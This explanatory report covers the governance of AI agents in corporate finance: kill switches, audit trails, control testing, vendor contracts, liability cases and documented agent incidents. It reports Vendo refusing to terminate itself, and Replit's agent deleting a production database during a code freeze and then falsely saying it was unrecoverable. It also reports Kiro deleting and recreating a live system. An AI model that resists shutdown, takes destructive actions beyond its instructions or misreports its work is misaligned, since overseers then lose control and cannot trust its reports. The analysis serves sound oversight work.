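For some tasks, stopping halfway is harmful. If an agent has closed a supplier's old record but not yet opened the new one, the firm can't pay that supplier. The firm should decide in advance which state the agent must return to if it is interrupted. In this case, the agent should reopen the old record.

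Staff also need to be able to report problems without going through the person who owns the agent. Hagen answers for the agent's results, so she has some reason to play down a rise in duplicates. If the supervisor thinks Hagen is ignoring a rise, the supervisor should be able to go to the risk team or internal audit without asking Hagen first.

Firms worry about who can stop an agent. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten governance specialists on behalf of Credo AI, an AI governance company. One asked, "Where's the kill switch in the chain?" Others feared agents that keep setting themselves new tasks with no clear owner to switch them off. In a survey of 370 executives for the same paper, 80.2 percent rated automatic blocks on policy violations as critical or highly critical. Ten interviews are too few to show how common the fear is, but any firm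 would do well to ask who can stop its own agents.

The people with authority to stop an agent need a method that doesn't depend on its cooperation, such as disabling its account. According to Lichtenberg, a staff member asked Vendo before the Fortune conference to terminate itself and give control back to a person, and it refused. Refusing may have been right, since otherwise any customer could shut the service down. Project Vend's organizers had to intervene from outside when Claudius announced, after a dubious vote, that an employee was the shop's new chief executive.

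The batch supervisor at the manufacturer sees the invoice agent's output every day, so she should be among the people who can stop it. She also has to know what will keep running after she pauses it. If she disables the agent's account at 3:50 p.m., the payments it has already scheduled will still go out at 4:00 unless someone in treasury holds the batch.

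## Keeping records and testing that the controls work

After the batch supervisor pauses the invoice agent, someone has to work out what the agent did. An outside auditor may ask about the same payment eight months later, when the supervisor has forgotten the details and the vendor has replaced the model. The firm can answer only if it decided beforehand what to record. The auditor will also want evidence about the thousands of payments nobody has questioned, so the firm has to test its controls too.

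### What a record has to hold

Auditors have a useful standard for their own working papers. According to CalCPA, the California accountants' society, an experienced auditor with no connection to the job must be able to understand how the team used AI and why it reached its conclusions. A note that the team used an AI tool isn't enough. The manufacturer can apply the same standard to invoice 417, the duplicate. These entries are invented:

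| The record holds | Entry for invoice 417 |
|---|---|
| Agent identity | AP-AGENT-01 |
| Who it acted for | Itself, after an email arrived |
| Instruction | Instruction set 14 and the text of the email |
| Model and configuration | Exact model version, confidence threshold and available tools |
| Inputs | The invoice PDF, and copies of the order and delivery record as they stood that morning |
| Tool calls | Each request the agent sent to another system, with the reply |
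| Approvals | The supervisor's approval of the batch, with the list she saw |
| Result | Invoice entered and $4,800 scheduled for payment |

The record must contain copies of the agent's inputs, because a link to the order would show the current version, which a purchasing clerk may have edited since the agent used it. The record of the approval must include the list as the supervisor saw it, or nobody can judge whether she could have spotted the duplicate.

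Emett and colleagues ask for most of these items, plus any confidence scores. They also want the amount of documentation to match the risk, because recording everything in detail can cancel out the efficiency gained by using an agent. The systems that receive the tool calls should log them independently, because an agent's own notes can be false.

An agent's explanation of its decision may not describe what actually led to it, since the model generates the explanation in the same way as the rest of its output. Financial Executives International's *AI Is In Your Financial Processes. Are Your Internal Controls Ready?* notes that even the people overseeing an AI system may be unable to inspect its logic. The explanation is worth keeping as a lead, but an investigator has to check it against the tool calls before treating it as evidence that a check took place. Suppose the agent attaches the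 comment "Matched to order 7120, no duplicates found" to invoice 417. If it never searched for earlier invoices from that supplier, it had no basis for writing "no duplicates found".

### One payment in two systems

The accounting system and the platform that runs the agent keep separate logs, and their clocks may differ by a minute or two. Suppose the agent starts on invoice 417 at 10:14, notices that the supplier has already billed the whole order, and marks the match as doubtful. Then the connection drops, the run ends, and the platform automatically tries again. On the second run, the agent misses the earlier bill and enters the invoice.

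The accounting system now has one entry by AP-AGENT-01, while the platform has two runs for the same invoice, one of them with a warning. If nothing links the entry to a particular run, the investigator has to guess from the times. She could easily conclude that the entry came from the first run and that the supervisor approved the payment despite a warning, when the warning never reached the supervisor.

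A shared identifier prevents this mistake. The platform gives each run a number, and its software writes that number into a reference field on every accounting entry the run creates. The entry for invoice 417 then contains the second run's number. The model shouldn't copy the number itself, because it might copy it wrongly.

The trail can break again at the bank. If the accounting system pays both invoices in one transfer of $9,600, the bank statement shows only the total, so the firm has to keep a list of the invoices behind each transfer. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) adds that shared service accounts weaken the trail, which is another reason to give each agent its own identity.

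### When management relies on an agent

The firm needs stronger evidence when it relies on an agent's output for a financial control. Under Emett and colleagues' working definition, management relies on an AI system when it depends on the system's output as part of the evidence that an ICFR control is well designed or works in practice.

In the first, AI matches journal entries to their supporting documents, and management approves the postings using only the AI's output, which counts as reliance. The firm has to document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose its samples and resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to show that the control was well designed and worked.

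In the second case, the AI suggests matches, but the person responsible for the control repeats the matching for all or a sample of the items and documents the review and approval. The firm is not relying on the AI here, so it may need proportionately less evidence about it.

By this definition, the manufacturer relies on its agent even though a supervisor approves every batch, because she bases her approval only on the agent's list. The manufacturer would stop relying on the agent only if she looked at the invoices and orders herself.

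The second example is too generous if the reviewer repeats only a sample. If she redoes 25 matches out of 1,000, the other 975 still depend on the AI. Her sample can support a conclusion about how often the AI makes mistakes, but the firm should justify the sample size as carefully as if it were relying on the AI.

The evidence also depends on how people supervise the work. Elggren, Qiu and Norton (2026), in *AI for ICFR*, an article from the accounting firm Crowe, expect a sign-off, a repeated calculation or other corroboration for each item when a person reviews output before use. They expect exception logs, a history of threshold changes, and evidence that staff dealt with alerts on time when people step in only for exceptions.

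Accounts differ on how many firms have reached this point. FEI describes AI as already embedded in journal entry processing. KPMG's *AI Assurance, Risk, and Governance* (2026), which draws on the firm's work with finance leaders, reports that companies still largely keep AI out of that work because they are concerned about governance and auditing. Neither source gives figures. FEI sells a framework for managing such systems, so it has some reason to describe them as common.

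### Why auditors can test a fixed control once

The manufacturer's accounting system rejects any invoice above $10,000 from the agent's account. A tester can submit invoices for $9,999, $10,000 and $10,001 and check that the system rejects only the last. The system will apply the same rule to the 40,000th invoice unless someone changes the rule.

Auditors look at general IT controls to show that nobody has changed a program. These controls govern who can change the program, who tests and approves the change, and who has access to the data. If they work, auditors can rely on the result of one test for the whole year.

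The result of testing an automated control can even carry over to the next year, a practice called benchmarking. SAPinsider's *Develop an Effective SAP Automated Controls Benchmarking Strategy* quotes a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies. Under that standard, an auditor may conclude that an automated control "continues to be effective without repeating the prior year's specific tests". The consultancy Protiviti (2022) says three years is generally considered a suitable interval before a new baseline test, though the standard sets no timeline. Protiviti also warns that benchmarking may not be available in high-risk areas such as revenue.

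This reasoning fails for agents because their output varies from run to run and a vendor can update the model even if the firm's own change controls work perfectly. *Considering Recent COSO Guidance*, from the Texas accountants' society (TSCPA), makes the broader point that firms have usually applied COSO's framework to repeatable systems that follow defined logic.

KPMG reports that some early adopters avoid the problem by having AI write code, which then does the work. The manufacturer could ask a model to write a program that compares invoice numbers, have someone review and test the program, and then lock it. The program gives repeatable results, so auditors can test it like any other fixed control. It won't handle a supplier's format that nobody anticipated, but the firm can send any invoice the program doesn't recognize to a clerk.

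### How many items to check

For work that the agent does itself, the tester needs a sample. Suppose the agent gets a share *p* of its invoices wrong. The chance that one randomly chosen invoice is correct is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them are all correct is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The tester wants a sample large enough that an agent this bad would pass with no errors at most 5 percent of the time:

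$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05$$

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the sample size:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For an error rate of 5 percent, the result is 58.4, so the tester needs 59 invoices. For 1 percent, it is 298.1, so she needs 299. If she finds no errors in 299 invoices, she can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one invoice in 2,000 is a duplicate, she would need 5,990 invoices with no duplicates.

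These numbers apply only if she finds no errors. A plan that allows one error needs 93 invoices for the 5 percent limit and 473 for the 1 percent limit. She has to choose the plan before she starts. If she checks 59, finds an error and then extends the sample to 93, she gives the agent two chances to pass, and her confidence falls below 95 percent.

The formula also assumes that she chooses the invoices at random from the whole period she wants to describe. Fifty-nine invoices from one quiet day are weak evidence of the error rate during the rush at the end of the quarter. And it assumes that she recognizes every error she sees. If she notices only half of them, finding no errors in 59 invoices supports an upper limit of about 10 percent instead of 5.

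An agent can have a low overall error rate and still handle one group of documents badly. In one of Emett and colleagues' example cases, a legal team used AI to find termination clauses in supplier contracts. The AI was accurate on clean PDFs but much less accurate on scanned faxes. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 5 percent of the contracts are faxes and the AI gets 30 percent of those wrong, compared with 0.5 percent of the PDFs. The overall error rate is about 2 percent. A random sample of 59 contracts would contain about three faxes and have roughly a 30 percent chance of showing no errors. A team that depends on the faxes should draw a separate sample of them.

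The result doesn't measure the amounts involved either. One wrong invoice in 299 could be for $40 or $9,800, so the firm may want to check every large invoice and sample only the rest.

### When the model or prompt changes

A sample is evidence about the version of the agent that produced it. If the manufacturer replaces instruction set 14 with set 15 on 1 July, 59 clean invoices from the spring are no longer good evidence about the agent's work in the autumn. The tester may need to check another 59 from after the change. If the model or prompt changed every month and each version needed its own sample, she would check 708 invoices a year, which would take 59 hours at five minutes each.

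The firm can reduce this by keeping a fixed set of test invoices with known correct answers, including those the agent once got wrong, and running the agent on them before each change goes live. If the change only rewords the greeting in emails to suppliers and every result stays the same, the firm probably doesn't need to check a new sample of payments. A new model calls for a new sample even if it passes every test, because it may fail on invoices that nobody thought to include.

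None of this works unless the firm knows when the agent changed. Emett and colleagues want firms to treat prompts, thresholds and connections to data sources as controlled settings, with a version history, documented approval and a way to return to the previous version. The change record for instruction set 15 would contain the old and new wording, the reason for the change, the test results, the names of the people who requested and approved it, and the exact time it went live. The tester needs that time to match invoices to versions. As with other settings that affect what reviewers see, someone other than the person who made the change should approve it.

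KPMG advises firms that fix an AI system to consider whether the problem was also a control deficiency. If the manufacturer rewrites the agent's matching instructions after the duplicate payment and treats the change as a routine improvement, it may miss a weakness that belongs in its annual assessment.

### What binds auditors and what is advice

The binding rules for audits of US listed companies have no special test for agents. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing internal control over financial reporting (ICFR), requires more audit attention where the risk of a material weakness is higher. A material weakness is a flaw serious enough that the controls could fail to prevent or catch a significant error in the accounts. An agent that schedules most of a firm's payments would therefore usually deserve more attention than one that sorts mail.

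The PCAOB has also amended its standard on audit evidence. The changes emphasize controls over information technology and apply to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (Federal Register, 2024). According to CalCPA, auditors who test a company's controls over electronic information must now also test the relevant general IT controls. The amendments cover technology in general and don't specifically address AI.

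More guidance for auditors may follow. The PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* lists no AI-specific standard among its current projects, but the board's staff plan guidance on how companies and auditors use what the board calls "super intelligence". For private companies, the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) issued a practice aid in October. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the aid advises auditors to find out early how far a company relies on AI, including indirectly through departments outside accounting. The AICPA's standards board is considering guidance on agents, according to Accounting Today's *AICPA Auditing Standards Board plans future projects*.

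Everything else here is advice, including COSO's guidance. The Institute of Internal Auditors, one of COSO's sponsors, covered the guidance in its magazine in March. The article, *COSO Issues GenAI Guidance* (Lamb, 2026), quotes the institute's chief executive, Anthony Pugliese, as saying that many organizations "are still determining how to manage the risks". It adds no separate test for agents.

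Audit firms' advice matters because their staff decide what evidence to ask for. KPMG reports that external auditors now ask whether AI is involved in financial reporting, sometimes every quarter. Elggren and colleagues expect auditors to look beyond the first successful test for evidence that management found and corrected problems throughout the year. Deloitte similarly recommends continuous monitoring, and wants management to agree early with its auditors on what evidence will be enough. A firm that waits until the end of the year may already have deleted logs from earlier months.

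It can be hard to tell whether AI is involved. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2026) warns of "invisible AI" inside ordinary accounting systems. A controller could truthfully say that her department never bought an agent, even though a feature in its accounting software already decides which invoices go to which reviewer.

Auditors face similar demands about their own tools. According to CalCPA, PCAOB inspectors have faulted audit firms that used AI to find unusual journal entries without documenting how they had calibrated it or assessed its false alarms. The inspectors considered this a deficiency even if the AI was right. One board member has warned that inspectors could instead demand so much documentation that AI becomes more expensive to defend than manual sampling. The same could happen inside a company, which is a reason to base the amount of evidence required on the level of risk.

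### The missing accrual

Testing a sample of an agent's entries can't reveal an entry that the agent should have made but didn't. In the COSO guidance's example of the supplier that switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the AI failed to record an accrual, an expense that a company enters before the bill arrives. A tester could have checked 299 recorded accruals, found them all correct, and still missed the one that the AI never recorded.

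The month-end comparison that caught the missing expense is called variance analysis. If the supplier's services cost $30,000 a month, the accountants expect $30,000 in that line and find zero. The comparison works because the expected figure didn't come from the AI. If the AI had also produced the forecast, and had assumed that no bill meant no expense, the two figures would have matched.

The control worked late, which delayed the month-end accounts and contributed to an adjustment the following month. Afterward, the team added alerts for changes in billing patterns, had the controller review the AI's accrual logic at each month-end, and set variance thresholds above which a person must investigate immediately. Thresholds can still miss small errors, since a missing $2,000 accrual would never trigger a $10,000 threshold. The firm could cover small suppliers by checking that each active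 contract has an expense or an accrual.

### Tolerances, silent updates and faulty monitors

A single failure usually means that a fixed control is defective, but an agent will make some mistakes even when it works as intended. Management therefore has to decide how many mistakes are acceptable. At 600 invoices a day over 250 working days, a 1 percent tolerance allows 1,500 errors a year. Staff can correct 1,500 wrong department codes at leisure, but if every error is a duplicate payment of $4,800, the firm pays out $7.2 million that it doesn't owe.

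Emett and colleagues expect firms to move toward separate tolerances for accuracy, data leaks, bias and other qualities. That is better than a single score, but they don't say what the limits should be. The manufacturer could set one limit for coding errors and a much lower one, in dollars, for duplicate payments. It should set both before it sees the results, because a manager who already knows that the agent's error rate is 1.8 percent will be tempted to decide that 2 percent is acceptable.

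Unannounced vendor updates are difficult to manage because the firm has no record of the change. In the legal team's case, a quarterly check found that a vendor's update to its text-recognition software had reduced accuracy. The team returned to the old version within 24 hours, but the faulty version could have been running for up to three months before the check. A firm can return to an old version only if the vendor still offers it.

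The manufacturer could run 50 of its test invoices every morning and compare the results with earlier days. A sudden change in the agent's confidence scores would be another warning sign. But if an update doubled the error rate from 1 to 2 percent, 50 typical invoices would produce about one error a day instead of one every two days, and the increase could easily look like chance for a week or more. The set should include plenty of difficult invoices, because a change is likely to appear in those first.

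The monitors can also fail without anyone noticing. In another COSO example, a compliance system used AI to find duplicate supplier records, but missed matches when staff added suppliers in a local currency format. A report showing no duplicates could mean that there are none or that the monitor is missing them. The firm can test the monitor as it tests human approvers, by planting a few known duplicates each month. Emett and colleagues also recommend that two people approve changes to what a monitor detects, and that rules that silence alerts expire.

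If the firm added a second AI monitor to watch the first, it would still have to check that the second one works. At some point, a person has to compare the results with something that no agent produced. For the manufacturer's payments, an accounts clerk can ask 20 suppliers each quarter what they believe the firm owes them and compare their answers with the ledger.

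## Agents supplied by other companies, and who answers in law

So far, the manufacturer has rented a model and its own IT team has written the invoice agent's instructions. Many firms will instead buy a finished agent, often as a feature of software they already use. Suppose the manufacturer gets its invoice agent from its accounting software vendor. People outside the firm now write the instructions, choose the model and decide when to change either.

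### What each company in the chain can see and change

IMDA describes a supply chain that runs from model developers through platform, tool and application providers to the firm that deploys the agent and the people who use it. One company can fill several of these roles. For the manufacturer, the chain might look like this:

| Who | Contributes | Can usually see | Can usually change |
|---|---|---|---|
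| Model developer | The language model | Text sent to the model, if its terms let it look | How the model behaves for every customer |
| Platform provider | The service that runs the agent | Runs, errors and volumes | Default settings and available models |
| Tool provider | A company-registry search, for example | The agent's queries | The answers it sends back |
| Application provider | The invoice agent itself | Instructions, tool calls and confidence scores | Instructions, thresholds and choice of model |
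| Manufacturer | Invoices, orders and permissions | The ledger and the bank account | What the agent may do, and whether it runs |
| Batch supervisor | Approvals | The list on her screen | Her own decisions |

No company in this chain can see everything that went wrong. The application provider can find out that the agent never searched for earlier invoices, but it can't know that "INV-0417" and "417" refer to the same debt. The manufacturer can discover that it paid twice, but not why. It probably has a contract only with the application provider, so it can't demand an explanation from the model developer.

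IMDA treats outside supply as a separate risk factor because a firm with less visibility and control is more likely to suffer a failure.

### Why the deploying firm stays accountable

The manufacturer answers for the agent because it decided to use it for payments, gave it access to the ledger and can switch it off. It also owes its suppliers money whatever software it uses. Holding the manufacturer responsible can seem unfair because it can't inspect the software, but it knew that when it bought the agent and could have given it less to do.

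In practice, people disagree about who answers. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose companies use AI in their core business. Ten described having to put blind faith in other companies' compliance, and some felt that even visiting a supplier's site wouldn't confirm it. Three saw the AI provider or product developer as accountable for the system. The interviewees came from the researchers' own networks and discussed AI in general, so the numbers are weak evidence of how common these views are. The interviews do show how an accountability gap can start when a buyer assumes the seller is checking.

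### Disclosures and logs

Before buying, the manufacturer should ask which model the agent uses, which other companies' services it calls, what it does with the firm's data and what it is known to do badly. IMDA also recommends asking for access keys limited to particular tasks, a separate identity for each agent, and logs of tool calls and data access. The manufacturer should keep the logs in its own storage, because it may need them most during a dispute with the vendor.

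A vendor may refuse to reveal its agent's instructions because competitors could copy them. The manufacturer can accept this if it gets the version number, advance notice of changes and a chance to run its own test invoices before the changes take effect.

An information security certificate is weaker evidence than it looks. Some people interviewed by McCormack and colleagues said that auditors had discussed findings with a company before issuing the official report, and that staff bonuses could depend on certification. The certificate also doesn't show whether an agent matches invoices correctly.

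### What a contract can and cannot transfer

IMDA advises firms to look for provisions on security, performance and data protection, and to reconsider the deployment if there are gaps. The security terms should settle who holds the agent's credentials, who fixes a vulnerability and how quickly each side must report a breach.

Performance guarantees need careful reading. A promise that the service will be available 99.9 percent of the time says nothing about accuracy, since an agent can be available all month and wrong throughout. Suppose, with invented figures, that the vendor guarantees 99 percent accuracy and the agent handles 600 invoices on each of 21 working days:

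$$600 \times 21 \times 0.01 = 126 \text{ permitted errors a month}$$

If the vendor misses the target, it credits the manufacturer $300, which is 10 percent of the $3,000 monthly fee. A single duplicate payment costs $4,800. The guarantee gives the vendor some reason to improve, but the manufacturer still bears nearly all the loss.

An indemnity is a promise to cover certain losses. It may apply only to claims that outsiders bring, which would exclude money the manufacturer overpaid. It may also have a cap, such as one year's fees. The application provider can promise notice of a new model only if its own suppliers notify it, so the manufacturer should ask for a clause that covers changes by those suppliers.

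A small buyer won't get all of this. It then has to choose between narrowing the agent's work and refusing the agent.

### Narrowing the use, and refusing it

A firm can narrow its use of vendors' agents by confining them to their vendors' own products, as MSD does by default. According to IMDA, the reasoning is that each vendor has tested its agent in its own environment, but may not have exhaustively tested actions that cross into someone else's. The standards for connecting different vendors' agents are also still immature.

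Under this rule, the manufacturer's agent could work inside the accounting software but couldn't log in to the bank's website or the purchasing system. That would stop an error in one system from spreading to the others. It would also stop the agent from matching invoices to orders, unless purchasing sent the accounting software a read-only copy of its orders each night.

The rule helps less if the product is powerful. If the accounting software handles both supplier records and payments, the manufacturer still has to separate those duties inside it.

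A firm should sometimes refuse an agent supplied by another company. IMDA's guidance on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that works as a personal assistant through chat apps, advises against using it unmodified in systems that handle financial transactions or sensitive data. Its makers launched it with limited security controls, and third-party add-ons bring further risks. I would refuse any commercial agent that makes irreversible payments if the firm can't stop it independently, can't get its logs, or can't find out when it changes. The same product might be acceptable for drafting replies that a clerk reads before sending.

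### Dividing work by accountability

A firm that narrows an agent's use has to decide which tasks to hand over. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) argues against choosing them by how easily another system can call them. It distinguishes the interface boundary, where a user starts a task and software routes it, from the accountability boundary, where evidence, review, sign-off and responsibility sit. AI agents make it easy to move the interface boundary to another company, but the accountability boundary may stay where it was.

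They ask how much it costs to verify an output well enough to rely on it, and whether responsibility for it can pass to someone else through a contract, a warranty or insurance. The answers lead to three strategies:

- **Component:** if checking is cheap and responsibility can move, the firm can buy the task as a service. Reading the amount and date from an invoice is an example, because anyone can compare the result with the document.
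- **Integrated:** if checking is expensive or responsibility can't move, the accountable organization keeps control of the evidence and the sign-off. An audit conclusion is an example. Outside software can still do some of the calculations.
- **Dual-track:** if a process contains both kinds of work, the firm splits it. An outside service can score a supplier's risk, but a named person or committee inside the firm approves the supplier.

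The manufacturer should use the dual-track approach for this process. It can buy invoice reading and initial matching, but should keep payment approval and the records that justify payments in-house.

Hydari and Muzaffar also write that when a firm gets this wrong, business rules drift out of its own systems into prompts and agent workflows, where nobody owns, tests or updates them. They call the accumulated work of finding and repairing these rules "rule debt". For example, the manufacturer's policy might be that a clerk handles any invoice without an order number. If that policy exists only in the vendor's prompt, the vendor can change it without knowing it was a policy.

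The evidence for the theory is thin. Its seven propositions are untested. Hydari and Muzaffar chose and coded the six illustrations themselves, and they say these are not empirical tests. They cite reports that Walmart automated some supplier negotiations but kept the limits and approvals in-house, which fits the theory but is only one case. Part of the argument is also nearly true by definition, since a firm that can't transfer responsibility keeps it. The two questions are still useful when a firm decides what to buy. The claim that firms accumulate rule debt when they ignore these questions is plausible, but nobody has measured whether they do.

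A firm could also reasonably buy more of the process from outside if insurers began to cover agents' payment errors or if checking became much cheaper.

### Why an agent cannot be the defendant

IMDA's framework is voluntary, so its statement that deployers remain accountable doesn't settle who is liable. Anyone who takes a dispute to court must first identify a defendant.

Courts hold legal persons liable, meaning human beings and entities such as companies. Legislation gives a company a name, its own property and directors who must respond to a lawsuit. No major legal system has done the same for AI agents. An agent owns nothing, so the injured party would collect nothing from a judgment against it. A legislature could create a new kind of legal person for agents, but unless it also required capital or insurance, firms could use agents to escape their debts.

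Ordinary negligence law already directs responsibility to the people around the agent. California's general rule, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarizes it, makes every person responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care in managing their property. Under that rule, the agent is something a person or company manages.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In the best-known case, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It answered that a passenger who had already traveled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page that said passengers could not apply after traveling. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused. An airline employee later admitted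 that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it.

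Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. Rivers found all five. He reasoned that customers had no reason to know that one part of the website was more reliable than another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, for a total of C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The decision carries limited weight as a precedent because it did not come from a court, as Business Law Today points out, and because Air Canada defended itself poorly. The airline gave no information about how the chatbot worked and relied on contract terms without producing them. A firm that could show careful testing might do better on negligence. The case also concerned a chatbot that only gave information, whereas an agent might have issued the refund itself.

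Even so, the tribunal did not mention a supplier in its reasoning. Moffatt dealt with Air Canada, so Air Canada had to pay. If another company had built the chatbot, the airline would have had to recover the money from that company separately.

### California's AB 316

California has since barred one version of the airline's argument through a statute, AB 316. The governor approved it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, when a plaintiff alleges that AI caused harm and sues a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" it, the defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

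This covers the whole chain, from the model developer to the manufacturer, but doesn't make any of them automatically liable. The plaintiff still has to prove the case, and defendants can still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of others. The manufacturer could argue, for example, that its vendor changed the model without warning, but not that the agent acted alone and so nobody is responsible. The wording also seems to stop a vendor from using that defense if the manufacturer sues it.

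TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of the bill, while the state's labor federation supported it. The law firm Baker Botts thinks the law only makes explicit what courts would probably have decided anyway. It advises companies to investigate vendors, document their deployments and allocate responsibility clearly in contracts. A defendant can still argue that others share the fault, so those records may affect how much it pays.

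### Proposals to make developers liable

Several American proposals would put more of the cost on developers, but none is law. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

The SAFE AI Act goes further. It would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed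 it, the manufacturer might not benefit directly, because a business that loses money through its own agent may count as a customer rather than a third party.

The EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports renewed calls for liability rules after recent incidents with agents, and notes that responsibility is difficult to assign along the supply chain. The EU's AI Act, including the oversight duties in its Article 26, regulates how companies build and use AI but doesn't specify who compensates whom.

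### When a vendor's update changes the agent overnight

Liability determines who pays for a loss, often months later, while internal accountability determines who must act, which may mean within the hour. A firm can win full compensation from a vendor and still make the same mistake the next week because nobody fixed the process.

The manufacturer's agent normally sends a clerk any invoice without an order number, about 24 of the 600 invoices each day. One Monday night, the model developer releases a new version, and the vendor's product switches to it automatically. The new model is better at filling gaps, so it infers the missing order number from the supplier and the amount, and sends the clerk only two invoices a day.

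From inside the firm, the fall in unmatched invoices looks like progress. It doesn't trigger the manufacturer's stopping rule, which applies when more than 5 percent of an hour's invoices fail to match. By Thursday evening, the agent has guessed 66 order numbers and got nine wrong. The firm has paid $21,000 on five of those nine invoices, for goods that haven't arrived.

On Friday morning, the clerk mentions to Ruth Hagen, head of accounts payable, that she has had almost nothing to do since Tuesday. Hagen can act before she knows whose fault it is. She disables the agent, asks treasury to hold the day's payments, and has two clerks enter the urgent invoices. Paul Stenning in IT asks the vendor what changed. That afternoon the vendor finds that the model version had changed and restores the old one. Stenning runs the firm's test invoices, including some without order numbers, and Hagen agrees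 to restart the agent on Monday.

She also has the accounting system reject any entry from the agent if the order number doesn't appear on the invoice. The rule now belongs to the manufacturer, and a new model can't change it. A second alarm goes off when unusually few invoices reach the clerk.

Settling who pays takes longer. Four suppliers return $16,800, but the fifth has gone bankrupt and keeps $4,200. The contract requires the vendor to give five days' notice of changes to its product. The vendor says it changed nothing because the model developer released the update. The indemnity covers only claims by outsiders, so it does not apply to the manufacturer's own loss. The manufacturer might win the argument about notice, but its lawyers would probably cost more than $4,200.

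The finance director signed that contract, so he answers for the missing clause on changes by the vendor's suppliers. He has to ask for it before the contract renews. If the vendor refuses, he and Hagen have to decide whether the agent should keep handling invoices, or only read them and leave the matching to the firm's own software.

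## Incidents in which responsibility was unclear

In the invented example of the overnight model update, Hagen learned within a day what had changed and who had signed the contract. Real incidents are rarely that clear, at least in public. Companies publish short statements, reporters rely on unnamed employees, and the agent's explanation may be false. A few cases from 2025 and 2026 are documented well enough to examine what authority the agent had, where that authority came from, and which check should have stopped the action.

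### Replit's agent and the code freeze

People build software on Replit by telling an AI agent what they want. In July 2025, the agent deleted a database of executive contacts belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who had been building an app there for nine days. It did so during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lemkin had told the agent many times to change nothing without permission.

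The agent could delete the contacts because it had access to the production database, which holds the live data, while doing development work. Lemkin had built the app entirely on Replit, using both its database and its agent, according to Fast Company, as reposted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. So Replit's design gave the agent most of its authority, which Lemkin tried to limit with chat instructions.

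LatestLY reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, began his public reply with "We saw Jason's post", which suggests that the company learned of the deletion from its customer's complaint. By then the agent had also wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually, while Fast Company credits Replit. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data.

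Masad wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". Replit began automatically separating development and production databases, improved its system for restoring data, and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. The first and last changes limit what the agent can do, instead of telling it again to be careful.

Much of the coverage focused on the agent's confession. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and gave itself 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophe. The confession, like other explanations that agents give of their own actions, is poor evidence of the cause.

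Wang and colleagues tested a better explanation for the Replit incident, that the software tests shared the live database. They rebuilt the incident offline, with an agent that had to fix a bug during a code freeze. In a control version, the tests used a temporary database and everything else stayed the same. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database, but in none of the 15 control sessions. This supports the explanation, although the researchers couldn't see Replit's logs. They also ran the rebuilt incident three times each with two commercial coding agents, Codex CLI and Claude Code. Both asked for permission, and neither deleted anything.

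### Amazon's Kiro

In mid-December 2025, a problem at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, disrupted Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that the disruption had lasted 13 hours and that AWS engineers had been using Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. The agent had decided to "delete and recreate" the system, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

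TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people. One said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

In what GeekWire called an unusually pointed rebuttal, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. The event affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. The Financial Times report, *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, includes Amazon's further explanation that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

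The two sides also disagree about whether there was a second outage. Three employees told the newspaper that an older Amazon tool, Q Developer, had been involved in an earlier one. In its rebuttal, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". In its statement to reporters, it made the narrower claim that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", according to The Decoder. Outsiders can't settle this because AWS never published its internal report.

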